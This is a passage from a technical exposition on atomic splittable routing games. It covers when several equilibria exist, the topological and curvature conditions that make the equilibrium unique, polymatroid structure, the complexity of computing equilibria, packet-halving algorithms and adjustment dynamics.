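Orda and colleagues chose marginal costs that make both patterns equilibria, then constructed increasing functions that pass through those values. The functions differ between users and do not have the usual form, in which all users have the same cost per unit of flow. It remained open whether several equilibria can occur with costs of the usual form.

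*Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* gives a much simpler example, which has the usual form except that each player has its own cost functions. Three towns are connected in a triangle by roads on which traffic in both directions shares the same space. Each of three players starts at a different town and sends one unit of traffic clockwise to the next town, splitting it as they like between the direct road and the route along the other two roads. When a road carries $x$ units in total, it costs $x^3$ per unit for the player whose direct road it is and $x + 1$ per unit for the other two players.

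If every player takes its direct road, a player's marginal cost is $1 + 3 = 4$ there and $2 + 2 = 4$ on the long route, so nobody gains by moving. If every player takes the long route, each road carries two units. A player's marginal cost is then $(3 + 1) + (3 + 1) = 8$ on the long route and $2^3 = 8$ on its direct road, so again nobody gains by moving. Each player's cost is 1 at the first equilibrium and 6 at the second.

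Both patterns in this example remain equilibria if each player is replaced by a crowd of negligible travellers with the same prices, so the multiplicity does not come from the players' size. In the first pattern the direct road costs 1 and the long way costs 4, and in the second the long way costs 6 and the direct road costs 8. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, had already shown that nonatomic games can have several equilibria when costs differ between users, and that the shape of the network decides whether this can happen. If there are at least three players and their endpoints may lie anywhere, an undirected network guarantees uniqueness for all player-specific costs only if it has no cycle of three or more links, which makes it a tree with some of its links doubled.

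### Two equilibria with common costs

In 2009, Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues gave the first examples of multiple equilibria in which all players face the same delay on each link, in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*. This answered a question that Cominetti and colleagues had raised in 2006. The smaller example has two players and, like the 1993 example, four nodes with a link between every pair. Both players send their traffic from $s$ to $t$, and the other two nodes are $u$ and $v$. The large player has about 1,425 units of traffic and the small one about 285.

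| Link | Large player | Small player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ to $u$ | 500 → 504 | 0 → 0 | 500 → 504 |
| $u$ to $t$ | 500 → 504 | 100 → 95 | 600 → 599 |
| $s$ to $v$ | 500 → 504 | 100 → 95 | 600 → 599 |
| $v$ to $t$ | 500 → 504 | 0 → 0 | 500 → 504 |
| $v$ to $u$ | 0 → 0 | 100 → 95 | 100 → 95 |
| $s$ to $t$ | 425.4 → 417.4 | 185.4 → 190.4 | 610.8 → 607.8 |

Each cell lists the load at the first equilibrium, then the load at the second. Three of the links have a cost function made of two straight pieces, with an elbow where the steeper piece begins. On the links from $u$ to $t$ and from $s$ to $v$, the slope is 0.17 below a load of 599.34 and 0.55 above it. On the direct link, the slope increases from 0.57 to 1 at a load of about 609. The loads on all three links are just above the elbows at the first equilibrium and just below them at the second.

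The delays hardly change between the two equilibria, but the slopes do, and a large player's marginal cost depends heavily on the slope. At the first equilibrium, the large player's marginal cost is 1,360 on each of the three routes it uses, and the small player's is 1,120 on each of its two. At the second, these marginal costs are about 1,170 and 1,041. The corners in the cost functions are not essential. The equilibrium conditions involve only each function's value and slope at two loads, and rounding off the corner between those loads changes neither.

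The example proves that a game can have several equilibria, but its two equilibria are almost equally good for the players. The large player's average cost per unit is about 1,033 at both, while the small player's is 959 at the first and 956 at the second. *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* (2014), the journal version of the work, again presents two such examples.

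### Agreeing cycles

Bhaskar and colleagues found their examples by first working out how two equilibria of the same game, $x$ and $y$, must differ. Each player sends the same demand between the same points in both, so its loads at $y$ minus its loads at $x$ balance at every node and can be broken down into cycles. In moving from $x$ to $y$, the player adds traffic on each cycle's forward links $F$, which the cycle follows in their own direction, and removes traffic from its backward links $B$, which it follows in reverse.

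The cycle is an agreeing cycle if the total load never moves against the player's own change on it. That is, the total load does not fall on any link in $F$ or rise on any link in $B$. Two equilibria cannot have an agreeing cycle for any player. At $x$ the player has traffic on all the links in $B$ and could shift some of it to $F$, and at $y$ it could make the opposite shift. Since neither shift pays,

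$$\sum_F \mu_i(x) \ge \sum_B \mu_i(x), \qquad \sum_B \mu_i(y) \ge \sum_F \mu_i(y).$$

But on every link in $F$ the player's own load is higher at $y$ and the total load is no lower, so with increasing convex costs its marginal cost is higher at $y$. On every link in $B$ it is lower at $y$. Hence

$$\sum_F \mu_i(y) > \sum_F \mu_i(x) \ge \sum_B \mu_i(x) > \sum_B \mu_i(y) \ge \sum_F \mu_i(y),$$

a contradiction.

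In the four-node example, no player has an agreeing cycle. The large player moves traffic from the direct link to the two routes through $u$ and $v$. Each of those routes contains a link where the large player adds 4 units but the small player removes 5, so the total load falls. The total load also falls on the direct link, where the large player removes 8 units and the small player adds 5. Bhaskar and colleagues fixed this pattern of changes first and then looked for loads and cost functions to fit it.

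### Networks that guarantee uniqueness

If every possible set of changes on a network contains an agreeing cycle, no game on that network with increasing convex cost functions can have two equilibria. Uniqueness then depends on the shape of the network, not on which of these cost functions the game uses.

Two players have a unique equilibrium on any generalised series-parallel network, even if they travel between different points. These networks are built from a single link by repeatedly doubling a link, inserting a node in the middle of a link, or attaching a new link that leads to a dead end. A network is of this kind exactly when deleting links and shrinking links to a point cannot turn it into the four-node network with all six links. Every other network therefore contains the four-node example in some form. The proof of uniqueness follows the construction backwards. If the last step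 doubled a link, merging the two copies gives a smaller network that has an agreeing cycle. If the cycle uses the merged link and the two players' changes there have opposite signs, the change of the player with the agreeing cycle is at least as large as the other's. The same is then true on at least one of the two copies, and the cycle can use that copy.

With more players, the total change in traffic on a link can be opposite to a player's own change even when no single opponent's change is larger, so the condition on the network becomes stricter. Bhaskar and colleagues call two players the same type if they have the same demand, origin and destination. If all players travel from $s$ to $t$ and there are only two types, the equilibrium is unique on a series-parallel network, meaning one built from a single link from $s$ to $t$ by repeatedly doubling links and inserting nodes. On such a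 network, a player with more demand puts at least as much traffic on every link as a player with less, which extends the 1993 ordering beyond parallel links. Players of the same type therefore split their traffic identically, so we can add up their changes and treat the two types like two players.

A series-parallel network can have several equilibria with only three types of player. The second example of Bhaskar and colleagues has three nodes and five links: two parallel links from the origin to a midpoint, two from the midpoint to the destination, and one direct link from the origin to the destination. It has 198 players of one type and one of each of the other two. The direct link carries about 414 million units, and its load differs by 8 units between the two equilibria.

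For more than two types, the networks that guarantee uniqueness are the generalised nearly-parallel ones. They are built from pieces that each consist of two hubs joined by any number of separate paths. The pieces connect only at single nodes, in a tree structure. Players may start and end at any node. A network belongs to this class exactly when it does not contain the five-link network.

Richman and Shimkin (2007) had obtained the first result of this kind in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing*. They showed that when all players share one origin and destination but may have different costs, the networks that guarantee uniqueness are the nearly parallel ones and chains of them. Milchtaich had found the same class for nonatomic games with user-specific costs. Bhaskar and colleagues extended the theorem to arbitrary endpoints. They also showed that requiring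 all players to have the same costs does not guarantee uniqueness on any more networks once there are three types of player. Their uniqueness results for two players and for nearly parallel networks also hold when costs differ between players.

### How steep the costs may be

Few real road or data networks are nearly parallel, so a guarantee that depends only on the cost functions would be more useful. Rosen's paper of 1965 contains a test that can provide one, and Orda and colleagues applied it to routing. If $x$ and $y$ are both equilibria, neither the move from $x$ to $y$ nor the move back passes the test of the variational inequality, and adding the two inequalities gives

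$$\sum_i \sum_e \bigl(\mu_{i,e}(x) - \mu_{i,e}(y)\bigr)\bigl(x_{i,e} - y_{i,e}\bigr) \le 0.$$

If the cost functions make this sum positive for every two different sets of splits, there can be only one equilibrium. One can check this condition link by link, without knowing the network. Rosen's version also allows different weights for the players. With suitable weights, it shows that two players on a network of simple queues have a unique equilibrium if their combined demand is less than the capacity of each link. Orda and colleagues noted that the unweighted condition holds for two players when the costs are polynomials of degree at most 7, but not of degree 8 or higher.

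Altman, Başar and colleagues proved in *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs* (2002) that the equilibrium is unique for any number of players when costs have the form $a x^d + b$, taken from road-traffic models, with $d = 1, 2, 3$. For a given number $n$ of players, the theorem allows slightly higher degrees, and Shimkin's survey gives the limit as $(3n-1)/(n-1)$. This equals 5 for two players, although the survey also repeats the 1993 finding that the two-player equilibrium is unique up to degree 7.

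In July 2026, Harks determined exactly when the test succeeds. Take a single resource with cost function $f$, on which the players have loads $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that add up to $s$. Let the load of player $i$ change at the rate $u_i$, and let $U$ be the sum of these rates. As one moves in a straight line from $y$ to $x$, each resource contributes to the sum at the rate

$$f'(s)\Bigl(\sum_i u_i^2 + U^2\Bigr) + f''(s)\,U \sum_i z_i u_i.$$

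The first term is never negative. When $f$ is convex, the second is negative if the total load rises while the players who already have a lot of traffic on the resource cut back. Harks's main inequality limits how negative it can be:

$$U \sum_i z_i u_i \;\ge\; -\frac{n-1}{2(n+1)}\; s\,\Bigl(\sum_i u_i^2 + U^2\Bigr).$$

To prove it, we scale the changes so that $U = 1$. The sum $\sum_i z_i u_i$ is then at least $s$ times the smallest $u_i$, so only the case where the smallest $u_i$ is a negative number $-r$ remains to be checked. The sum of squares $\sum_i u_i^2$ is smallest when the other $n - 1$ players share the remaining change of $1 + r$ equally, so it is at least $r^2 + (1+r)^2/(n-1)$. Substituting this bound shows that the two sides of the inequality, divided by $s$, differ by at least $n(r-1)^2/(2(n+1))$, which is never negative.

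The two sides are equal when $r = 1$ and one player, who has the entire load, removes one unit while the others together add two. Suppose there are only two players. The first player's marginal cost is $f(s) + s f'(s)$. The total load rises by 1 and this player's own load falls by 1, so its marginal cost changes by $f' + s f'' - f' = s f''$. Its marginal cost rises although its load falls, and multiplying the two changes contributes $-s f''$ to the sum. The second player starts with no load and adds 2, so its marginal cost rises by $f' + 2f' = 3f'$, which contributes $2 \cdot 3f' = 6f'$. The sum is nonnegative as long as $s f'' \le 6 f'$.

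For $n$ players the condition is

$$x f''(x) \;\le\; \frac{2(n+1)}{n-1}\, f'(x) \qquad \text{for all } x \ge 0.$$

The ratio $x f''/f'$ is the percentage by which the slope grows when the load grows by one percent, so the condition limits how quickly a link may become steeper. Concave costs always meet it. Harks adds a second condition, that $f(x) + x f'(x)$ is strictly increasing. This expression is the marginal cost of a player who has the link to itself, and it does not increase where the cost is constant. The second condition therefore rules out cases such as two parallel links with the same constant cost, where every split between them is an equilibrium. Together, the two conditions make the test sum strictly positive, so the equilibrium is unique for any network and any demands.

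### Powers, road delays and queues

For a power $f(x) = x^d$, the ratio $x f''/f'$ is $d - 1$, so the condition becomes

$$d \le \frac{3n+1}{n-1}.$$

| Number of players | Highest whole-number degree that passes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 or 5 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 3 |

The limit is always above 3, so degree 3 meets the condition for any number of players. A polynomial with nonnegative coefficients meets it if its highest-power term does, because the condition holds term by term. The fourth-degree functions that road engineers use meet it with up to five players, with the two sides equal at five, and fail it with six or more.

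For the queueing cost $1/(k_e - x_e)$, the ratio is $2x_e/(k_e - x_e)$, which grows without bound as the load approaches capacity, so Harks's condition eventually fails however few players there are. The condition holds as long as the load is at most $(n+1)/(2n)$ of capacity, which is three quarters for two players and approaches one half as the number of players grows. The inequality involves only loads between those of the two equilibria being compared, so two players on a network of queues have at most one equilibrium at which every load is below three quarters of capacity.

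The condition becomes stricter as players are added because it covers every possible distribution of demand, including one large player among many small ones. The limiting nonatomic game, by contrast, has unique loads however steep its costs are. If all the players shrink together, any equilibria must approach the same Wardrop costs.

### What happens beyond the limit

A game that fails the test can still have a unique equilibrium. On parallel links, and among equal players with common endpoints, the equilibrium is unique however steep the convex costs are. By Harks's theorem, the condition is necessary for classes of cost functions. Suppose a class is closed under positive affine transformations, so that whenever it contains $f$, it also contains $\alpha f + \beta$ for every positive $\alpha$ and every constant $\beta$. Then every $n$-player game with costs from the class has a unique equilibrium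 if and only if every function in the class meets both conditions. For any function that fails, some game with rescaled and shifted copies of it has more than one equilibrium.

The theorem requires closure because the curvature condition involves only $f'$ and $f''$, whereas where an equilibrium lies also depends on the level of the costs. To build a counterexample, Harks has to adjust fixed charges until a chosen set of splits becomes an equilibrium. The theorem remains true when restricted to routing games on directed networks, and the counterexamples can have strictly positive costs and no directed cycles.

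With three players, degree 6 is the lowest that fails, and Harks's network for this case is small enough to work through. It has three left-hand links $L_1, L_2, L_3$ and three right-hand links $R_1, R_2, R_3$. Player $i$ can send traffic by $L_i$ alone, by $R_i$ alone, or by a two-link detour that takes $L_e$ and then $R_e$, for any $e$. Let each of the six links cost $119/150 + x^6/6$ per unit, let the connections between them be free, and let each player have a demand of 1.98. (Harks shows that one can also give the connections small copies of the same cost.)

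Suppose each player sends 0.98 over each of its own two links and 0.01 on each of the two detours over the other players' links. Every link then has a load of 1, at which its cost is 0.96 and its cost function has a slope of 1. A player's marginal cost is $0.96 + 0.98 = 1.94$ on each of its own links and $2(0.96 + 0.01) = 1.94$ on each detour, so this is an equilibrium. Solving the same equations for other splits that are the same for every player gives two more equilibria.

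| | On each own link | On each detour | Load of each link | Each player's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First equilibrium | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.88 |
| Second equilibrium | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.92 |
| Third equilibrium | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 2.29 |

Detours reinforce one another. When the others send more traffic over a player's links, the cost of those links rises more steeply with load. The player has most of the traffic there, so it has a strong reason to move some of it to the others' links. Each unit of traffic on a detour uses two links instead of one, so loads rise on every link. At the third equilibrium, each player's cost is about 21 percent higher than at the first, but no player can lower its cost by rerouting alone.

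Harks's general proof shows that other equilibria exist without computing them. It assigns each equilibrium a sign, $+1$ or $-1$, so that the signs in a game add up to $+1$ if there are finitely many equilibria and none is degenerate. The construction produces an equilibrium with sign $-1$, like the second one in the table, which therefore cannot be the only one. The curvature condition also determines whether certain learning dynamics are stable.

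### Polymatroids

The detours can prevent uniqueness because a player cannot simply move load from one link to another: it gives up one link and has to take two. Another route to uniqueness is therefore to require that players can always make such one-for-one moves. A polymatroid is a set of feasible splits that allows this. Suppose a company has to store 10 units of goods in three warehouses, A, B and C. Each warehouse can take at most 6 units of its goods, and A and B, which share a site, can take at most 8 together. The ways of dividing the 10 units within these caps form a polymatroid or, strictly, the base polytope of one.

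In general, a polymatroid has a cap for every group of resources, and the caps must have diminishing returns. This means that adding a resource to a group raises the cap by no more than adding it to only part of that group would. Here, warehouse C raises the cap by 6 on its own, by 4 when it joins A, and by 2 when it joins A and B. The demand is the cap for all the resources together. The simplest case is parallel links, where every group's cap is the whole demand. Another is the division of a demand among spanning trees, which are the minimal sets of links that connect all the nodes of a network. The routes of a general network do not have this structure, because a player who moves from a one-link route to a two-link route changes the sum of its loads.

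In November 2026, Harks proved that an atomic splittable game has a unique equilibrium whenever every player's feasible splits form the base polytope of a polymatroid. Players may have different polymatroids and different cost functions, and the functions may be arbitrarily steep as long as they are strictly increasing, convex and continuously differentiable. The theorem from July allows any feasible sets, but it requires players to share the same cost functions and limits the functions' curvature.

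The proof resembles the agreeing-cycle argument. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are equilibria with different total loads, and let $S$ be the set of resources with a lower total load at $x$. Some player $i$ then has less traffic on $S$ at $x$ than at $y$. Harks shows that this player has a trade $h$ with these properties:

- it is feasible at $x$, and the reverse trade is feasible at $y$;
- it adds load only to resources in $S$ on which the player has less at $x$;
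- it removes load only from resources outside $S$ on which the player has more at $x$.

Neither the trade at $x$ nor its reverse at $y$ can lower the player's cost, so $\sum_e (\mu_{i,e}(x) - \mu_{i,e}(y))\,h_e \ge 0$. But on edges where the trade adds load, the player's load and the total load are both lower at $x$, so the marginal cost is too. On edges where it removes load, the marginal cost is higher at $x$. Every term of the sum is therefore negative, which contradicts the inequality. If the total loads agree and only the players' shares differ, a similar trade gives the same contradiction.

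The difficult part is to show that such a trade exists. *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* had proved uniqueness for polymatroids in which any two splits differ by a set of two-way trades between pairs of resources, and left the others open. The spanning trees of the four-node network with all six links were among the open cases. Number the nodes 1 to 4, and consider the tree with links 12, 13 and 24 and the tree with links 14, 23 and 34. Suppose the trade must exchange 13 or 24 from the first tree for 14 or 23 from the second. Each of the four single exchanges creates a triangle in one of the trees, but exchanging both links at once leaves two spanning trees. Theorems about such multiple exchanges, which Harks adapted from matroid theory, show that the trade exists in general. So although two players sending traffic from $s$ to $t$ on this network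 can have two equilibria, they have only one if they instead divide their demand among its spanning trees.

Some structure of this kind is close to necessary for uniqueness. The sets of resources among which a player divides its demand form a matroid if they allow the same kind of exchange as spanning trees. If there are at least three players and none of them has a matroid, the players' resources can always be made to overlap so that there are several equilibria for some player-specific costs. The construction reproduces the triangle of towns, where each player divides its demand between a one-road route and a two-road route.

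The cost functions must also be smooth. Suppose that player 1 divides one unit between resources A and B, and player 2 divides one unit between B and C. A and C cost $4x$ per unit, and B costs $x$ up to a load of 1 and $10x - 9$ above it. Each player's marginal cost on B jumps at a load of exactly 1, so the players are at an equilibrium whenever they put a total of one unit on B and each contributes between 7/18 and 11/18 of it. (The paper that introduced this game gives the shares 1/3 and 2/3, which lie just outside this range because the player with 1/3 would gain by moving a little more to B.) The feasible splits are polymatroids, and the costs are convex and the same for both players, so the kink in B's cost function alone destroys uniqueness.

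## Computing an equilibrium and reaching it by adjustment

The existence proof relies on Kakutani's theorem, which gives no procedure for finding the equilibrium, even when there is only one. An analyst who knows every demand and cost function still has to compute it, and players who know much less have to reach it by changing their routes as costs change.

### What remains of convex minimisation

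In a nonatomic game with common costs, an equilibrium minimises Beckmann's function, so an algorithm can start from any flow and repeatedly reduce the function's value. This works because the function's slopes agree with every traveller's comparison of routes. Atomic players have such a function when they all face the same straight-line costs. Equal players with common endpoints have one even if costs are curved, as shown above. In these cases, standard convex minimisation methods find an equilibrium to any desired precision in polynomial time.

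Chien-Chung Huang gave a method that finds the exact equilibrium without numerical minimisation when all players share the same straight-line costs and the network is what he called well-designed. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018) explain in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions* that a network is well-designed if sending more traffic through it never lowers the socially optimal load on any link. Series-parallel networks have this property. They also point out that real applications hardly ever have straight-line costs or identical players.

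### Following the equilibrium as demand grows

Suppose link 1 costs $x$ per unit when it carries $x$ units, and a parallel link 2 costs $4 + 2x$. Player A has 4 units to send and player B has 1. We multiply both demands by $\lambda$ and increase $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. At first both players use only link 1, where A's marginal cost is $5\lambda + 4\lambda = 9\lambda$. This reaches 4, the marginal cost of the empty link 2, at $\lambda = 4/9$, and A then starts to split its traffic, sending $(4 + 15\lambda)/6$ units on link 1. At full demand A has $19/6$ units on link 1 and $5/6$ on link 2, while B still sends everything on link 1.

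Klimm and Warode, in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, follow equilibria in this way on any network, even if each player has its own straight-line costs. While every player keeps using the same links, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations and the loads change along a straight line. When some load falls to zero, or the cost of an unused link becomes low enough for a player to use it, a new set of equations takes over. Along the path, $\lambda$ sometimes has to fall for a while before it rises again. If all players have the same costs, $\lambda$ never falls, and the algorithm lists the equilibria for all demands from zero to the full demand in time polynomial in the length of the list.

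This path puts the problem in the class PPAD. In a PPAD problem, a solution must exist because it lies at the other end of a directed path whose starting point we know. Each step along the path is quick to compute, but the path may be exponentially long. Klimm and Warode prove that finding an equilibrium with player-specific straight-line costs is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in the class. Their proof turns the problem of finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game, given as a table of wins and losses, into a routing problem. The result holds even for two players on a network that can be drawn without crossing links.

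A fast algorithm for these routing games would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, including finding equilibria of ordinary two-player games. The theorem does not prove that no such algorithm exists, and it concerns the worst case, so many networks may still be easy to solve. It also does not apply to common costs, for which convex minimisation finds an equilibrium. Klimm and Warode show that finding a Wardrop equilibrium is also PPAD-complete when several classes of negligible travellers have different straight-line costs, so the difficulty does not come from the players' size.

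### Curved costs

When cost functions are nonlinear, even a very simple game can have an equilibrium with irrational loads. If a single player divides one unit between a link that costs $x^2$ and a link with constant cost 1, its marginal costs are equal when $3x^2 = 1$, so it sends $1/\sqrt{3}$ over the first link. An algorithm can only approximate such a load, and the usual aim is for the number of steps to grow slowly with the number of correct digits.

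Bhaskar and Lolakapuri give two algorithms for common convex costs on parallel links. Both rely on the fact that each player has the same marginal cost on every link it uses. Let $M_i$ be this common level for player $i$. Adding up the conditions $c_e(x_e) + x_{i,e}\,c_e'(x_e) = M_i$ over the $p$ players who use link $e$ gives

$$p\,c_e(x_e) + x_e\,c_e'(x_e) = \sum_i M_i.$$

The left-hand side rises with $x_e$, so the levels determine the total load, and each player's load is then $(M_i - c_e(x_e))/c_e'(x_e)$. In the earlier example on Pigou's network with demands of 3/4 and 1/4, the levels are 1 for A and 7/8 for B. On link 1 the equation is $3x = 15/8$, so the total load is 5/8. A's load is $1 - 5/8 = 3/8$ and B's is $7/8 - 5/8 = 1/4$.

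Both algorithms must now find the levels that produce the right demands. Raising one player's level increases what that player sends and reduces what the others send, so the first algorithm can use binary search. It guesses a level for one player, searches for the levels that give the others their correct demands, and then checks whether the chosen player sends too much or too little. These searches are nested, so the running time is exponential in the number of players. The second algorithm groups players who use the same links. The division of demand within a group does not affect the total loads, so the algorithm can replace its members with players of equal demand. The groups are not known in advance, and trying all the possibilities takes time exponential in the number of links.

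On a general network, the difficult part is finding the total loads. If we knew them, $c_e(x_e)$ and $c_e'(x_e)$ would be fixed numbers, and player $i$'s equilibrium split would be the one that minimises

$$\sum_e \left( c_e(x_e)\,y_{i,e} + \tfrac12\,c_e'(x_e)\,y_{i,e}^2 \right),$$

because the slope of this function at $y_i = x_i$ is the player's marginal cost. That is a convex problem that each player could solve separately. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri trace the observation to work by Swamy on tolls.

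They also prove that a related question is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions one can check quickly. Given a network with common convex costs and a number $C$, the question is whether the game has an equilibrium at which no player's cost exceeds $C$. The proof turns each instance of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target, into a network game. The construction uses a game with several equilibria, whose properties they checked with Mathematica. If a game has only one equilibrium, computing it answers the question, so the cost bound can add difficulty only when there are several.

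The complexity of finding just one equilibrium remains open for common nonlinear costs on general networks. Harks describes the known results as incomplete even for polynomial costs, with algorithms for restricted sets of splits and hardness results for questions with extra requirements. The PPAD result does not settle the problem because it requires costs that differ between players.

### Halving the packets

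For straight-line costs on parallel links, Harks and Timmermans found a way around the lack of a potential, even when every player has its own cost functions $a_{i,e}x + b_{i,e}$. They let players send only whole packets of some size $k$ and then make the packets smaller. If a player removes one packet from link $e$, it saves

$$a_{i,e}(x_e + x_{i,e} - k) + b_{i,e}$$

per unit of traffic, and if it adds a packet there, it pays the same expression with $+k$ in place of $-k$. The players are at a packet equilibrium when nobody can save more by removing a packet from one link than it pays to add the packet to another.

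It would be possible to choose a tiny packet from the start and add packets one by one, letting the players readjust after each. Harks, Max Klimm and Britta Peis had already analysed such an algorithm, but their bound on its running time grows with the cube of the number of packets per player. A demand of a million packets takes only seven digits to write down, so the algorithm can be exponentially slow in the length of the input. Halving the packet size twenty times also turns one packet into about a million, and this is the basis of the faster method:

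1. Start with a packet larger than any player's demand. Nobody can send anything, and the empty network is an equilibrium.
2. Halve the packet size. The old loads are still feasible, but some players may now gain by moving one of the smaller packets.
3. Repair the equilibrium. Harks and Timmermans let the player with the most to gain move one packet, then make further single-packet moves to refill the link that lost a packet and relieve the link that gained one.
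4. If a player's unsent demand is at least one packet, add a packet on the link where it costs that player least, and let the players readjust.
5. Return to step 2 until the packets are small enough.

In the example with the demands 4 and 1, the packet equilibria are as follows.

| Packet size | A on link 1 | A on link 2 | B on link 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | not yet sent |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | not yet sent |
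| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 3.125 | 0.875 | 1 |
| No packets | 3.167 | 0.833 | 1 |

For example, with packets of size 1, taking a packet off link 1 lowers A's cost by $8 - 1 = 7$ per unit and putting it on link 2 raises A's cost by $4 + 2 = 6$, so A moves one packet. B then adds its single packet to link 1.

The method finds the exact equilibrium even though the packets never reach size zero. Once we know which links each player uses, we can find the loads by solving linear equations. If the inputs are fractions, so are the loads, and a formula for the solution gives a lower bound on every nonzero load. When the packets are much smaller than this bound, a computed load close to zero means that the exact load is zero. In the table, A appears to use both links and B only link 1, and the equation $2a + 1 = 4 + 4(4 - a)$ for A's load $a$ on link 1 then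 gives $a = 19/6$. The packet size that guarantees the right links can be extremely small, with a number of digits that grows roughly with the number of players times the number of links, but each halving takes only one more round.

With straight-line costs, the equilibrium conditions form a linear complementarity problem: each load is at least zero, each marginal cost is at least the player's lowest, and one of the two must hold with equality. Harks and Timmermans note in their preprint that fast methods exist for several types of such problems, but that theirs does not seem to belong to any of them.

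### Why successive equilibria lie close together

Each repair is quick only if the new equilibrium is near the old one. Let $x$ be an equilibrium with packets of size $k$ and $y$ one with packets of size $h$. Write $s_e = x_e + x_{i,e}$ for the total load plus player $i$'s own load at $x$, and $t_e$ for the same sum at $y$. Suppose that the player has traffic on link $e$ at $x$ and on link $f$ at $y$. At $x$ it does not gain by moving a packet from $e$ to $f$, and at $y$ it does not gain by moving one from $f$ to $e$. With the subscript $i$ dropped from the costs, this means that

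$$a_e(s_e - k) + b_e \le a_f(s_f + k) + b_f, \qquad a_f(t_f - h) + b_f \le a_e(t_e + h) + b_e.$$

Adding the two cancels the fixed charges:

$$a_e\bigl(s_e - t_e - (k+h)\bigr) \le a_f\bigl(s_f - t_f + (k+h)\bigr).$$

The sum therefore cannot be more than $k + h$ higher at $x$ on link $e$ and also more than $k + h$ lower at $x$ on link $f$, since the left side would be positive and the right side negative. This holds regardless of how steep the costs are. Large discrepancies would create this situation for some player, because a player with more traffic on some links must have less on others.

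How large the total discrepancy can be depends on the number of players. In one example, twenty players have one unit each. A middle link costs $x$, and a left and a right link each cost $10 + x/10$. Ten players may use the middle or left link, and the other ten may use the middle or right link. With packets of size 1, one equilibrium has the first ten all on the middle link and the others all on the right link. Moving from the middle link to the left would raise a player's cost from 10 to 10.1, and moving from the right link to the middle would leave it at 11. With packets of size 1/2, one equilibrium has every player splitting evenly between the two available links. The load on the left link is 0 in the first equilibrium and 5 in the second.

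Harks and Timmermans state a bound that does not involve the number of players. It would limit the change on any link to less than $3/2$ times the number of links times the old packet size, which is 4.5 here, so the example contradicts it. With more players on each side and costs adjusted to match, the change grows in proportion to their number. In November 2026, Harks proved a bound that does include the number of players. With $n$ players and $m$ resources, the total loads at the two equilibria differ by at most

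$$\frac{n\,m(m+1)}{2}\,(k + h)$$

on any resource. Parallel links are a special case of this theorem, so packet-halving can still work in polynomial time there, although the repairs may involve more packets than the 2022 analysis allowed for.

### From parallel links to polymatroids

The November paper extends packet-halving to all games in which the players' feasible splits form polymatroids, such as divisions of a demand among spanning trees. The cost functions are again straight lines that may differ between players, and Harks computes the exact equilibrium in polynomial time. On general networks, computing an equilibrium with the same cost functions is PPAD-complete, so the difficulty depends on which splits the players can choose.

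On parallel links, a player can move a packet from any link it uses to any other. With polymatroids, the caps may block such a move, so several packets may have to move together. To bound the distance between two packet equilibria, Harks combines single-packet moves into cycles that alternate between moves possible at one equilibrium and moves possible at the other. If every resource in a cycle had a discrepancy larger than $k + h$, the inequalities above would imply that a marginal cost is strictly greater than itself. Every cycle therefore includes a resource with a discrepancy of at most $k + h$, and counting these resources bounds the total discrepancy.

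The caps cause a second problem because they have to be multiples of the packet size. Suppose a player has four resources, each group of resources may take as many units as it has members, and packets have size 2. Rounding the caps up gives 2 for $\{2\}$, 2 for $\{1,2\}$, 2 for $\{2,3\}$ and 4 for $\{1,2,3\}$. Adding resource 3 to $\{2\}$ then does not raise the cap, while adding it to $\{1,2\}$ raises it by 2, so the caps no longer have diminishing returns. Harks adds a correction to each group's rounded cap that depends only on the group's size and is large enough to restore diminishing returns. He then limits all caps to the player's demand, rounded down to whole packets. When the packet size is 1 or less, the caps are the original ones again.

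Harks also repairs the equilibrium differently. After each halving of the packet size, he freezes most of every player's load on every resource and leaves only a reserve free to move. The proximity bounds guarantee that the smaller packets have some equilibrium in which every load is at least its frozen amount. The number of free packets depends only on the numbers of players and resources, so adding them one by one is fast. The reserve must also include enough spare packets that the algorithm doesn't miss a profitable move because all the traffic it would shift is frozen.

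### Adjustment at frozen prices

Real players do not run algorithms of this kind together. When two users of two parallel links take turns choosing their best splits, they approach the equilibrium, as Orda and colleagues proved in 1993, but the argument does not carry over to more users. In July 2026, Harks studied a simpler rule for any number of players, which follows a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising functions. At each moment, every player takes its current marginal costs as fixed prices, works out the split $y_i$ that would be cheapest at those prices, and moves its actual split towards it:

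$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = y_i - x_i, \qquad y_i \text{ minimises } \sum_e \mu_{i,e}(x)\,y_{i,e} \text{ over } K_i.$$

The player does not need to predict how prices will change as it moves. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of these Frank-Wolfe dynamics, because no player has a cheaper split at the equilibrium prices.

The target $y_i$ can jump. On parallel links it puts all of the player's demand on the cheapest link, so a tiny price change can send the player in the opposite direction. The regularised form avoids this by adding $\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_e y_{i,e}^2$ to the sum that the player minimises, for some $\eta > 0$. This term makes it expensive to concentrate traffic, so the target changes smoothly with the prices. It also shifts the rest point slightly. If two players with half a unit each share Pigou's network, each has

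$$\frac{1 + \eta/2}{3 + 2\eta}$$

on link 1 at rest. This is 0.328 for $\eta = 0.1$, compared with 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium.

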